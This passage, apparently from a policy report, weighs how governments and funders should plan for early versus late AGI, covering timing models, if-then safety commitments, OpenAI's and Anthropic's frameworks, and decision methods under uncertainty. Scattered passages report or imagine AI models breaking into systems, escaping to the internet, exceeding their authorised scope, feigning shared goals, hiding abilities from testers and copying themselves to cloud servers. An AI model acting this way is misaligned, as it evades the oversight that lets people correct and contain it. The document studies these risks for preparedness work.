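They also argue that early arrival is more dangerous, which leaves more risk to remove. According to Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), the most promising ways of preventing an AI takeover use weaker, trusted models to monitor and train stronger ones, and they work less well when capabilities rise quickly. Early AGI would probably mean that improvements are easy to find, so progress would also be faster afterwards. However, today's models learn from human writing, which may make it easier to give them human goals, and AGI that comes late is more likely to use some other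 method. Forethought still thinks the risk is probably lower with late arrival. But a high risk creates leverage only if people can reduce it, and very fast progress would make that harder too.

Late arrival has its own advantages, because money, researchers and understanding have time to grow. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism movement, which supports much of this work, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, its resources would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027. Slower progress would also make it more likely that people could use human-level AI for some years before superintelligence arrived. Funders could then pay for AI systems to do research, and could add them far faster than human researchers.

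### Forethought's three scenarios

Forethought compares scenarios in which AI can do all AI research and development without people by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies reaches this point first, and the world looks much as it does now, with no binding treaty on advanced AI. By 2035, China might lead, or a government project might have overtaken the current companies, and society would have had about a decade to get used to AI like today's. By 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead.

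For work to prevent a takeover, leverage is the reduction in the risk of takeover multiplied by the value of the future people would have without one. The second factor matters because preventing a takeover achieves less if a dictator or a war would ruin the future anyway. Two researchers, called Mia and Will in the note, each estimated this value by multiplying the chances of four things going right. They assumed that nearly all the value lies in reaching a future close to the best possible. The table lists Mia's estimate before Will's, and each percentage assumes that no takeover occurs and that everything in the rows above has gone right.

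| What has to go right | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No group of fewer than 20 people controls nearly all resources | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a great war or an engineered pandemic, does lasting damage | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values hold power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| They think those values through well and strike good bargains with people who hold others | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
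| Published value of the future | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

Mia's future is worth 29% more with 2035 than with 2027, and Will's 54% more, which the note summarises as 30% to 50%. The two disagree almost fivefold about how good the future will be, but only the ratio between dates affects this choice. (Mia's four figures for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, so her 2035 future is worth about 75% more than her 2045 one, not the 93% in the note.)

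Nearly all of the gap between 2027 and 2035 comes from the two rows about values. If Mia and Will had given 2027 the same figures as 2035 in those rows, the gap would have been 4% for her and 6% for him. These rows are also among the least certain inputs. Mia calls her numbers in both "illegible guesses", and Will is particularly unsure about the last row. They write that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have led them to rate the 2027 future highest. They at first expected later dates to be better, but changed their minds when they saw how much a larger role for China lowered their estimates. They think the lasting point is that planners should count the value of the future at all.

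### How much more early work has to achieve

Suppose that AGI is three times as likely to arrive in 2035 as in 2027, and that the future is worth 1.5 times as much if it arrives in 2035. To be equally worthwhile, work aimed at 2027 then has to cut the risk of takeover 4.5 times as much (3 × 1.5) as work aimed at 2035. If a team could lower the risk by 0.2 percentage points in the 2035 scenario, it would have to lower it by 0.9 points in the 2027 one.

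The figure depends more on the odds than on Forethought's estimate. Early work would have to achieve only 1.5 times as much if the two dates were equally likely, but 15 times as much if 2035 were ten times as likely. A minister might also refuse to judge the future by whether its rulers have the right values, which is an unusual test for a government. If she counts only the lives that would be lost in a takeover, and expects about the same number at either date, the factor of 1.5 no longer applies and early work has to achieve three times as much.

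Forethought gives different advice to different people, setting aside how likely each date is. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start now should focus on the early scenarios, where skilled people will be scarcer than money. Funders should focus on dates closer to 2035, since nobody could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars by the end of 2027. People who want to improve the future in other ways, for example by making coups harder, should tentatively plan for 2045. Their work is useful only if there is no takeover, and Forethought thinks a takeover is less likely if AGI comes late.

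On this advice, a government's model testers should concentrate on systems that might appear within two years, while its grants should go towards building up organisations that will be useful in the mid-2030s.

### Earlier theories of timing

Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), written when AGI seemed further away, considered the related question of when an hour of work does the most good. His main reason for delay was "nearsightedness", meaning that someone who spends ten years on a distant danger may find that she chose the wrong danger or remedy, or that others would have done the work anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

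Other kinds of work are more valuable when done early. A movement heading in the wrong direction loses less if someone corrects it soon, and people who train early have longer to use their training. Recruitment can compound, so an hour spent on it early can bring in a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to be done in sequence, so it helps to start early, though Ord was least sure how much this mattered. He concluded that people should spend the next decade mainly on strategy, training and growth, and leave most research on specific risks until afterwards.

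That decade ended in 2024, so by Ord's own schedule the move towards specific research should already have begun. He had relied on a survey in which the median expert expected roughly human-level AI by 2040, then 26 years away. His own median for transformative AI is now 2038, which leaves much less time for recruits to bring in further recruits and less reason to put off direct work.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, put some of these considerations into a formula. He compared AI that arrives "soon", within 20 years, with AI that arrives "later", in the 50 years after that. He assumed that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it grows with the logarithm of the resources spent on it. Doubling the effort then adds the same amount each time, and an extra unit of work adds an amount proportional to 1/r, where r is the total that everyone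 will have spent before the solution is needed. The value of an extra unit of early work, divided by that of an extra unit of late work, is

(p_soon / p_later) × (n_soon / n_later) × (r_later / r_soon)

Here p is the probability of the scenario, and n measures how well people today can foresee the work it will need. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Their medians were 0.22 for the first ratio, 1.5 for the second and 10 for the third, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, work on early arrival is about three times as valuable as work on late arrival, even though early arrival is much less likely, mainly because the later problem would receive ten times the resources.

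That model assumes that work done now has no effect on how much work others do later. Cotton-Barratt's other model assumes instead that effort grows exponentially and that a 1% boost today still means 1% more effort decades later. Growth then makes today's contribution larger, but it makes everyone else's larger in the same proportion. Under logarithmic returns the two effects cancel, so the date drops out of the calculation. The value of early work relative to late work is then the ratio of probabilities, 0.22, multiplied by the ratio of the work already done on the two problems, which had a median estimate of 3. The result is 0.66, which makes late work about 1.5 times as valuable as early work. So whether growth is a reason to prioritise late arrival depends largely on whether today's effort attracts more effort.

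Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay somewhere between the two models and hesitated to take either result at face value. In the first model, the lowest estimates anyone gave for each ratio would make early work worth about an eighth as much as late work, and the highest would make it worth about 150 times as much. The result also depends on the assumption about returns. If an extra unit of work added an amount proportional to 1/√r, the factor of 10 would fall to about 3.2, and early and late work would be almost equally valuable. He concluded only that neither is better by several orders of magnitude, so an excellent opportunity in one is usually worth more than an ordinary one in the other.

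If returns were logarithmic, the minister could also work out how to split a budget. In the example where early work has to achieve 4.5 times as much, it does so when total spending on 2035 is 4.5 times total spending on 2027. Suppose that other people will spend 100 million on preparing for 2027 and 1,000 million on preparing for 2035, and that the two problems are about equally hard. She should then put the first 122 million of her own money into 2027, even though AGI is more likely to arrive in 2035 and the future would be better if it did. She should divide anything beyond that between 2027 and 2035 in the ratio 1 to 4.5. In practice she may not find enough qualified people to employ before the end of 2027, which is why Forethought advises funders to favour later dates.

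### Ord's advice on the portfolio

In his 2026 essay for Forethought, Ord gives different advice to society at large and to specialists. He strongly recommends that governments, civil society and academics do more to prepare for early arrival, because they are least prepared for it. The professionals who already work on AI risk are hedging strongly against early arrival, and he worries that some have gone further and are betting on it. He admits he can't be sure, since nobody can easily see everything they are working on. One reader disagreed, complaining that researchers who work on problems other than alignment hardly ever ask how anyone would solve them if AGI came soon.

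Ord argues that some slow projects do far more good than anything quick. In 2009 he and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. More than 10,000 people have since joined, and he reckons it has had thousands of times the impact of his giving alone. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he estimates that a five-year project might lose a fifth, or even half, of its expected value because AI could come too soon. A project with ten times the impact of the quick alternative would still be at least five times as good.

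Ord estimates that a five-year book project would keep 80% of its expected value, but this accounts only for the chance that the book comes too late. He adds that direct work on AI safety is worth more now than it will be later, because so few people do it, and that this sometimes matters more than the risk of missing the deadline. If scarcity doubled the value of direct work today, the book would have to be more than 2.5 times as valuable as that work, before adjusting for lateness or scarcity, to be the better choice.

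The possibility of late arrival also affects which plans look attractive. Ord points out that by 2035 different companies may lead, China may make its own advanced chips, and high unemployment may have made strict regulation popular. He is therefore less willing to compromise his principles to please the people who run today's companies and governments, and more open to proposals that would fail now.

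In the interview, Ord recommends that people specialise rather than each hedge, as long as somebody is working on each plausible date. Similarly, officials who live near a volcano need an evacuation plan in case it erupts this year, and they should also start on earthworks to divert the lava in case it erupts later. Different engineers can do the two jobs. People may avoid slow projects because they fear that years of work will become useless, but Ord thinks that feeling like a "chump" afterwards doesn't make the original decision wrong. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt worried that a similar fear would keep people away from work on early arrival, because they would look foolish if AGI didn't come.

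### Whether work for one date helps at another

Another reader accepted much of Ord's essay but thought most people should still focus on early arrival. This reader gave AI about a 25% chance of fully automating AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five, and so had much less reason to discount early arrival as unlikely. The reader's more original objection was that work aimed at early arrival usually remains useful if AGI comes late, while work aimed at late arrival tends to be less useful if AGI comes early.

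If that is true, it can reverse the choice. Suppose that AGI has a 20% chance of coming early and a 60% chance of coming late, and that a project does 10 units of good if AGI arrives at the time it was designed for. If neither kind of work transfers, the early project is worth 2 units on average and the late one 6. But if the early project keeps 80% of its value when AGI comes late, and the late project keeps 20% when AGI comes early, the early project is worth 6.8 and the late one 6.4. With the late project still at 20%, the early project is worth more as long as it keeps more than about 73% of its value.

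Nobody appears to have measured these percentages. Forethought agrees that direct work on early scenarios builds a community of researchers who could turn to other problems later, but warns that people can't always postpone work on late arrival without loss. Recruiting students or building up AI safety research in China takes years whenever it starts. Another reader doubted that preparing for early arrival does so little harm if AGI comes late, because companies such as Anthropic have used the prospect of early AGI to justify advancing the technology.

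The percentage probably differs a great deal between projects, so the minister should estimate it for each one. A team she hires to test next year's models can also test the models of 2035, if its funding continues. A crisis plan written around today's leading companies would need rewriting by 2035. A ten-year programme to train safety engineers would have produced few, if any, by the end of 2027.

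## Plans that take effect when a capability appears

The minister can tie some of her measures to something she can observe instead of betting on a date. An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated measure if AI shows a stated capability. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer promises, or a regulator requires, that particular safeguards will be in place if a model has a particular capability. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer delays the model's release, or even its training.

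People who disagree about timelines can accept the same promise to introduce safeguards when a capability appears. Those who expect the capability next year expect safeguards soon, while those who expect it in 30 years, or never, expect to pay for little more than testing.

### The parts of a commitment

Karnofsky calls the capability that triggers a commitment a tripwire. His main example, for chemical and biological weapons, is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance (perhaps above 10%) of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He imagines someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise.

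The ideal test would give one group of such people the model and another group only ordinary resources, such as textbooks and search engines, then compare how many in each group succeeded. Nobody could run that test safely, so testers use substitutes. Volunteers can attempt the hardest steps in a laboratory with a harmless pathogen. A human expert can play the part of the AI, which reveals where novices most need help. Most testers use much cheaper tests, such as questions about biology. Bad answers suggest that a model is safe, because it is unlikely to be a good adviser. Good answers don't show that it is dangerous, because it might still be little help in a laboratory.

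If the model has the capability, the developer may release it only if a determined person would reliably fail to get such advice from the released version. The developer may store the model only where terrorists are highly unlikely to steal the weights. A separate team can check the first condition by trying to defeat the safeguards. At first, the developer usually decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, but Karnofsky thinks the commitments will probably succeed in the long run only with qualified outside auditors and the force of law.

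The developer also needs a margin, because tests can underestimate a model and safeguards take time to build. Suppose a safeguard takes L months to build, the developer tests its models every t months, and the dangerous ability doubles every d months. Work on the safeguard should start when the ability reaches 2^(−(L + t)/d) of the dangerous level. If the safeguard takes eight months, and the interval between tests and the doubling time are both four months, work should start at one eighth of the dangerous level. A developer that waited for a test to show the full ability could finish the safeguard a year late. Few dangerous abilities can be measured this neatly, but faster progress still requires an earlier warning.

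A planner who uses if-then commitments still has to predict which capabilities will be dangerous and how much warning she will get. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, therefore say that the commitments only partly remove the need for prediction. A warning of a few months is also useless for a treaty that takes 17 years, unless the negotiators have already done most of the work. Karnofsky thinks the method suits a few large, preventable disasters better than harms that build up through many small incidents, such as discrimination by hiring software.

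### OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers AI abilities that could lead to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and build working attacks on them. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

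OpenAI sets in advance the automated test scores that suggest a model may have crossed a threshold. Experts can then investigate further. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's top management decides, and a committee of its board oversees the decision. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development.

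In April 2025 OpenAI had not worked out what safeguards a model at the Critical level would need. It promised to "halt further development" until it had specified them, and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. A critic argued in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the document "isn't much of a commitment", because it generally didn't say how sure OpenAI had to be that safeguards worked.

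### OpenAI's decisions in 2026

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in GPT-6 Astra, which it was still developing. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it was introducing stricter security controls and pausing internal work with Astra only where that work didn't yet meet them.

By 1 September, OpenAI had decided that Astra was its first model at the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests in which the model found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI also judged its own safeguards sufficient for release, and two days later it released Astra, which its *Safety overview* (2026) calls the most capable model it had broadly deployed. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra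 for advanced cybersecurity work.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt depends on what counts as specifying a safeguard. OpenAI could argue that the controls it announced on 7 August were the missing standard, so it only had to stop work that didn't meet them. But in that case, it set the standard in the same week it first needed one. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was still rewriting the framework on 18 August.

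OpenAI's longer pauses had less to do with the framework. After other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July, the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the break-in and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. The company held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

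On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training exploited a faulty network setting to get limited internet access. OpenAI halted the training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, the Chinese news site IT之家's summary of OpenAI's November post *Managing frontier AI risk*. Reuters reported in September that the company had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

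| What OpenAI did | What it had written beforehand | What it decided at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Declared Astra Critical | The definition of the threshold | Whether the evidence was strong enough |
| Limited access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities | Adequate safeguards must be in place before release | Who would get access, and that the safeguards were adequate |
| Paused Astra work that fell short of new security controls | Development must halt until OpenAI specifies Critical safeguards | What the safeguards were, and that other work could continue |
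| Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks | OpenAI must review safeguards that seem to be failing | To pause, and for how long |
| Halted training and testing for 11 days | The same duty to review | To halt, and for how long |
| Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Safeguards against a misaligned model must be in place before release | How much disobedience was too much |

The framework thus set out when OpenAI should become alarmed, but gave little guidance on what to do next. It was still useful, because the company acted when it couldn't rule the ability out instead of waiting for proof. The company also took on real burdens, including new monitoring that uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. But nobody can tell how much of this OpenAI would have done without the break-in that had embarrassed it only weeks before.

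### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Anthropic originally promised to pause training or release if its safeguards fell short, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise.

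Anthropic argues that the danger to the public depends on what all developers do. If one company paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this hadn't happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for, so it revised the pledge before keeping it had meant giving up anything to a less careful rival.

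The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, a future model might help a team of experts make a biological weapon far worse than Covid-19. Anthropic thinks every developer of such a model should be able to show that even well-funded attackers are unlikely to steal it or defeat its safeguards. Anthropic itself promises protections at least as strong as its current ones, applied to more uses. It will meet some of the stricter standards if it is confident that its competitors are doing the same.

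Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post of his personal views. He points out that the company could always revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. GovAI thinks, on balance, that honesty about such limits is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. Both points are reasonable, but they mean that the minister should never have relied on the original pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by 8 July. Some revisions strengthened it. In April, for example, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports.

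OpenAI's framework has a narrower exception for competition. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it confirms that a rival has released a comparably dangerous model without them. It must announce the change publicly, judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep stronger safeguards than the rival. This exception is harder to abuse than a general right to revise, but OpenAI wrote it and decides when it applies.

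A law could ease this problem by holding every developer in a country to the same rule, so that none falls behind a domestic rival by obeying it. Anthropic thinks third parties should eventually judge all leading developers' safety arguments. Foreign competitors would not face such a rule unless their own governments adopted a similar one.

### Different triggers for security and jobs

Sarma and colleagues advise matching each measure to its own evidence, which gives security and labour policy different triggers. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even if nobody can buy it yet, because someone could steal it or misuse it inside the company. Officials therefore need access to models before release and staff who can test them. They must also judge whether a new ability would help an attacker who still has to obtain materials or get past existing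 defences.

Job losses, wages and productivity are better triggers for helping workers than a model's test score, because a model that can do a translator's work doesn't put her out of a job until her clients use it. But the help has to be ready before the trigger is reached. Sarma and colleagues estimate that unemployment insurance, retraining programmes and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs need years of legislation and administration. Parliament could, for example, set up a wage-insurance scheme now and have payments begin automatically when unemployment in the most affected occupations rises by two percentage points within a year.

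This approach assumes that the disruption takes years. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that if AI replaced many kinds of office worker at once, the scheme might run out of money, and there might be no new jobs to retrain people for. They would fund research and training continuously, without any trigger, because stopping and restarting wastes money.

### How much AI research is automated

One of Sarma and colleagues' triggers for reconsidering the later dates for AGI is AI having automated more than half of AI research. Whether that has already happened depends on how it is defined.

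Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it and set the company's research priorities.

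| Measure or threshold | What it counts | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Sarma and colleagues' trigger | AI research that AI has substantially automated | Over 50% |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Merged code that Claude wrote | Over 80% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Research and development that Claude leads, under human supervision | 26% |
| Anthropic's policy threshold | Speed of AI progress | Two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace in one year |
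| OpenAI's High threshold | Help for researchers, compared with 2024 | As if each had a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant |
| OpenAI's Critical threshold | Research ability, or speed compared with 2024 | A superhuman research agent, or new generations of models in a fifth of the time for several months |

Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code passed 50% some time ago. The share of work Claude leads is about halfway to 50%, and another rise like the last one would take it past that mark by February 2027. Anthropic used its own models to rate who led the work, and no outside body has the internal records to check the result. Merged code is easier to count but less relevant, because writing code is only part of research.

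The thresholds for speed differ too. If AI did a share s of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go 1/(1 − s) times as fast. Doubling the speed, which is roughly Anthropic's threshold, would require a share of 50%, while OpenAI's threshold of five times the speed would require 80%. Real gains would probably be smaller, because experiments take time and computing power even if they are designed quickly. Sarma and colleagues warn that more automation may only keep progress from slowing. A share above 50% would therefore be a good reason to reconsider the later dates for AGI, but not proof that an explosion of progress had begun.

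### Doubts about automatic triggers

Sarma and colleagues want each of their indicators to prompt a review rather than an automatic response. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten benchmarks that researchers expected to last for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They think a threshold is hard to define in advance, that people will argue about its importance when a model crosses it, and that no one can foresee what response the circumstances will require.

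Their history is weaker evidence against if-then commitments than it may seem, because no government had promised to act when a model passed an exam. OpenAI had promised to act on Critical cyber ability, and it did change its behaviour. This suggests that a written promise can matter, though one company's response to its own threshold doesn't prove that governments would respond too.

People can also get used to behaviour that would once have alarmed them. The forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines promises a cautious person might have made in 2020, such as pausing if an AI appeared deceptive or pretended to share its developers' goals. Models have since done such things, or nearly done them, and the post argues that companies should now pause as if they had made those promises. One weakness of this argument is that anyone choosing thresholds in hindsight can pick ones that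 models have already crossed. Someone in 2020 might equally have promised to pause when a model passed a professional exam, which turned out to be fairly harmless.

Tests can overstate or understate a model's abilities. Astra scored 100% on a public test of its ability to attack software, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training and built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. A model might also hide an ability if it recognised that it was being tested. Developers can protect against missed abilities by acting whenever testers can't rule out a danger, as OpenAI did in August. But as models improve, testers will be able to rule out less, and this policy will apply to more safe models.

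Even a correct alarm does little good if nobody in government knows how to respond. Mengesha and colleagues suggest imagining that an unreleased model has copied itself to rented cloud computers. Officials can ask now who would detect it, which agency would take charge, and whether anyone could legally make the cloud company shut the computers down. In a small pilot, the researchers rated 13 of the 65 capabilities they thought a government might need, such as containing a model or working with other countries. In some scenarios where people lost control of an AI, a government needed as many as 12 of the 13, with no substitute for any of them. The ratings are only the team's own first judgments, but a minister could run the same exercise with her officials before she writes a threshold into law.

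## Measures that help whenever AGI arrives, and where the two agendas conflict

A trigger determines when a government will use a measure, but the government still has to decide which measures to build in the meantime. The easiest to justify are those that would be useful whether AGI comes early or late, and some of these also help people AI is harming now.

### Robust decision making

Robust decision making is a method for choosing under deep uncertainty, when experts can't agree on the probabilities or on the model that would produce them. It starts with the policies, whereas planners usually start with a forecast and look for the policy that does best if the forecast is right. Analysts test each policy in a computer model of many possible futures, find the conditions in which it fails, revise it and test it again. They prefer a policy that does tolerably well in almost every future to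 one that is ideal for the most likely one.

An early study compared a carbon tax, subsidies for clean technology, both together and neither. The analysts ran a model with 30 uncertain inputs for 1,611 futures. All of these matched the record from 1950 to 2000, but their emissions for the middle of this century differed by up to tenfold. The combination of tax and subsidies proved robust.

Nobody has a comparable model of AGI, but a minister can apply the same reasoning to a small table. A policy's regret is its loss minus the loss from the best available policy in the same future. The losses here are invented.

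| Policy | Loss if AGI comes early | Loss if AGI comes late | Regret if early | Regret if late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present harms only | 100 | 10 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| AGI only | 40 | 30 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Mixed | 55 | 15 | 15 | 5 | 15 |

The minimax regret rule selects the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Here that is the mixed policy, although it isn't the best policy in either future. If the minister compared the largest losses instead, she would choose the AGI-only policy. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, explain why planners often prefer to compare regrets. If every policy does badly in one disastrous future, a rule based on losses chooses a policy only by its losses in that future, even when the choice makes almost no difference to them.

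If the minister is willing to assign a probability p to AGI coming early, she can also compare average losses. The average loss is 10 + 90p for the present-only policy, 30 + 10p for the AGI-only policy and 15 + 40p for the mixed one. The mixed policy has the lowest average loss when p is between 10% and 50%. If "early" means within five years, Toby Ord's estimate of about one in five falls inside that range. Daniel Kokotajlo's median of 2030 implies a chance slightly above 50%, which makes the AGI-only policy's average loss the lowest.

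### How easily the table changes

Small changes to the table can reverse the choice under the regret rule.

| Change | Largest regret, present only | Largest regret, AGI only | Largest regret, mixed | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 20 | 15 | Mixed |
| The mixed policy loses 61 if AGI comes early | 60 | 20 | 21 | AGI only |
| Preparation barely works, so the early losses are 100, 97 and 99 | 3 | 20 | 5 | Present only |
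| Officials add a future in which AGI comes within two years, with losses of 120, 70 and 95 | 60 | 20 | 25 | AGI only |
| Officials add a crash programme that loses 20 if AGI comes early and 60 if it comes late | 80 | 20 | 35 | AGI only |

The crash programme has a largest regret of 50, so nobody following the rule would choose it. But adding it to the list still changes the choice from the mixed policy to the AGI-only one, because it raises the best result available if AGI arrives early, and regret is measured against that result. Anderson and Zachary warn that this lets people manipulate a decision by proposing options they don't expect to win. They also show that the result can depend on very few futures, so a planner who avoids arbitrary probabilities may still make an equally arbitrary choice of scenarios.

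*The Scenario Culture* (2019) contains a blunter criticism, that the evidence for using this rule is weak and that it gives an unlikely future as much influence as a likely one. Comparing average losses is less sensitive to the assumed numbers here. If the mixed policy's early loss rises to 61, it still has the lowest average loss for any chance of early arrival between about 11% and 42%. The crash programme makes no difference to anyone who puts that chance between 10% and 50%.

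Anderson and Zachary describe a compromise in which planners set limits on the probabilities without choosing exact values. If the minister is confident only that the chance of early arrival is between 15% and 45%, she can choose the mixed policy over the other two in the original table, provided she accepts the loss estimates.

### Robust and timeline-contingent measures

In their RAND review, Sarma and colleagues divide policies by how much their value depends on when AGI arrives. A robust measure does reasonably well whether AGI comes early, late or never. Their examples for governments are technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking what those systems can do, and forums for international coordination. They expect these measures to remain useful even if a new design replaces today's models, because the measures build up institutions and don't depend on one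 technology.

A timeline-contingent measure is worthwhile only if AGI arrives within a certain period. For example, strict near-term safety requirements make sense if AGI is close, while waiting to see how jobs change makes sense if it is distant. Sarma and colleagues want officials to state their assumptions about when AGI will arrive and say when they will review them. Even a government that favours robust measures can use better forecasts to decide when to start or stop contingent ones.

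In a podcast published in September, the researchers David Frelinger and Karl Mueller described a similar approach to relations between countries, an "AGI Rideout" strategy (RAND, 2026). They want the United States to concentrate on getting through the competition with China without a war, and they don't tie the plan to one definition of AGI. Their model is the change in nuclear strategy between the 1950s and the late 1960s. Once both superpowers had weapons that could survive a surprise attack, leaders had less reason to act at once in a crisis. The comparison shows the value of having time to think, but it doesn't identify what would have the same effect as those weapons in a contest over AI.

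A measure can help whenever AGI arrives and still be a poor choice, because the same money might do more good elsewhere. A new testing laboratory, for example, might do less good than spending the same amount on fraud inspectors.

### The wrong pandemic

Britain's preparations for a pandemic show what can go wrong when a government plans for one scenario. According to Mengesha and colleagues, pandemic influenza topped the country's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the government didn't anticipate that people without symptoms would spread Covid-19.

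Hallett's *Module 1 report* (2024), the first from Britain's public inquiry into the Covid-19 pandemic, concluded that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". In 2019 many people at home and abroad thought Britain was among the best-prepared countries in the world. Its only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with one type of pandemic, and the government virtually abandoned it when Covid-19 arrived. Britain had no system it could quickly expand to test people, trace their contacts and isolate the infected. Such a system could have helped against many diseases, including some forms of influenza.

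Hallett also found that Britain was more vulnerable because its people were already in poor health and its hospitals were working near or beyond capacity. This supports part of the case for addressing present harms. A government that leaves its hospitals' computers easy to attack, or its benefit offices short of staff, enters any AI crisis in a weaker position. But Hallett observed that politicians are tempted to deal with the problem in front of them and put off preparing for an event that may never happen.

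### The pilot of capability-based planning

In summer 2026, Mengesha and colleagues piloted capability-based planning, a method defence planners have long used. It starts with what a government must be able to do instead of which disaster is most likely. The pilot covered four kinds of crisis: people losing control of an AI, someone using AI to concentrate power, biological attacks and cyberattacks.

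The researchers chose scenarios for variety rather than likelihood. For each kind of crisis, they picked three questions with two possible answers each, which gives eight combinations, and looked for a scenario to fit each combination. For cyberattacks, they asked whether anyone intended the harm, whether few or many people had the AI, and whether it acted without human approval. The paper lists the total as 28 scenarios in one passage and 29 in another. Declaring the questions in advance makes bias easier to see. Twelve of the 15 scenarios that the United States once used for national emergency planning involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities.

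They defined a capability as something a government can do to a particular target, such as cutting off an AI system already in use. For each scenario, they judged whether the capability would meet a need, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it. They then rated its effectiveness and its harmful side effects on three-point scales.

A government using the same ratings might count every capability that helps without severe side effects, only those that change the course of the crisis, or only those that have no substitute. Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries helped in most crises and ranked at or near the top under most rules. They ranked lower when only capabilities that change the course of the crisis counted, because they seldom did so. Mobilising institutions changed the course of the crisis in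 just 4% of scenarios, while containing an AI system already in use did so in 32%, more than any other capability.

Mengesha and colleagues estimate the gap between the capabilities a crisis demands and those a government could improvise. They put the gap at 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, but 38% for biological attacks and 36% for cyberattacks, where existing agencies could do more. The researchers suggest two cheap steps: choosing a lead institution for each kind of crisis, and checking which contacts officials already have at AI companies, suppliers and foreign regulators.

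These results are tentative because they cover only 13 of the 65 capabilities on the team's list, and the team rated each at most twice. Every scenario counted equally, so the choice of scenarios took the place of probabilities, as in the regret table. The researchers also compared their library with five British government scenarios for 2030. Each crisis fitted at least two of them, but few fitted "Slow Burn", in which AI changes least. All the library's scenarios were severe crises, so although the pilot can help a minister choose what to prepare for such crises, it can't help her decide how much of her budget should go to them instead of to victims of biased hiring software.

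### Five measures that might serve both agendas

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a framework that covers both today's harms and those of more advanced AI. It defines adaptation as reducing the harm from an AI capability, taking the capability and its spread as given. Climate policy similarly distinguishes adaptation, such as building flood defences, from cutting emissions.

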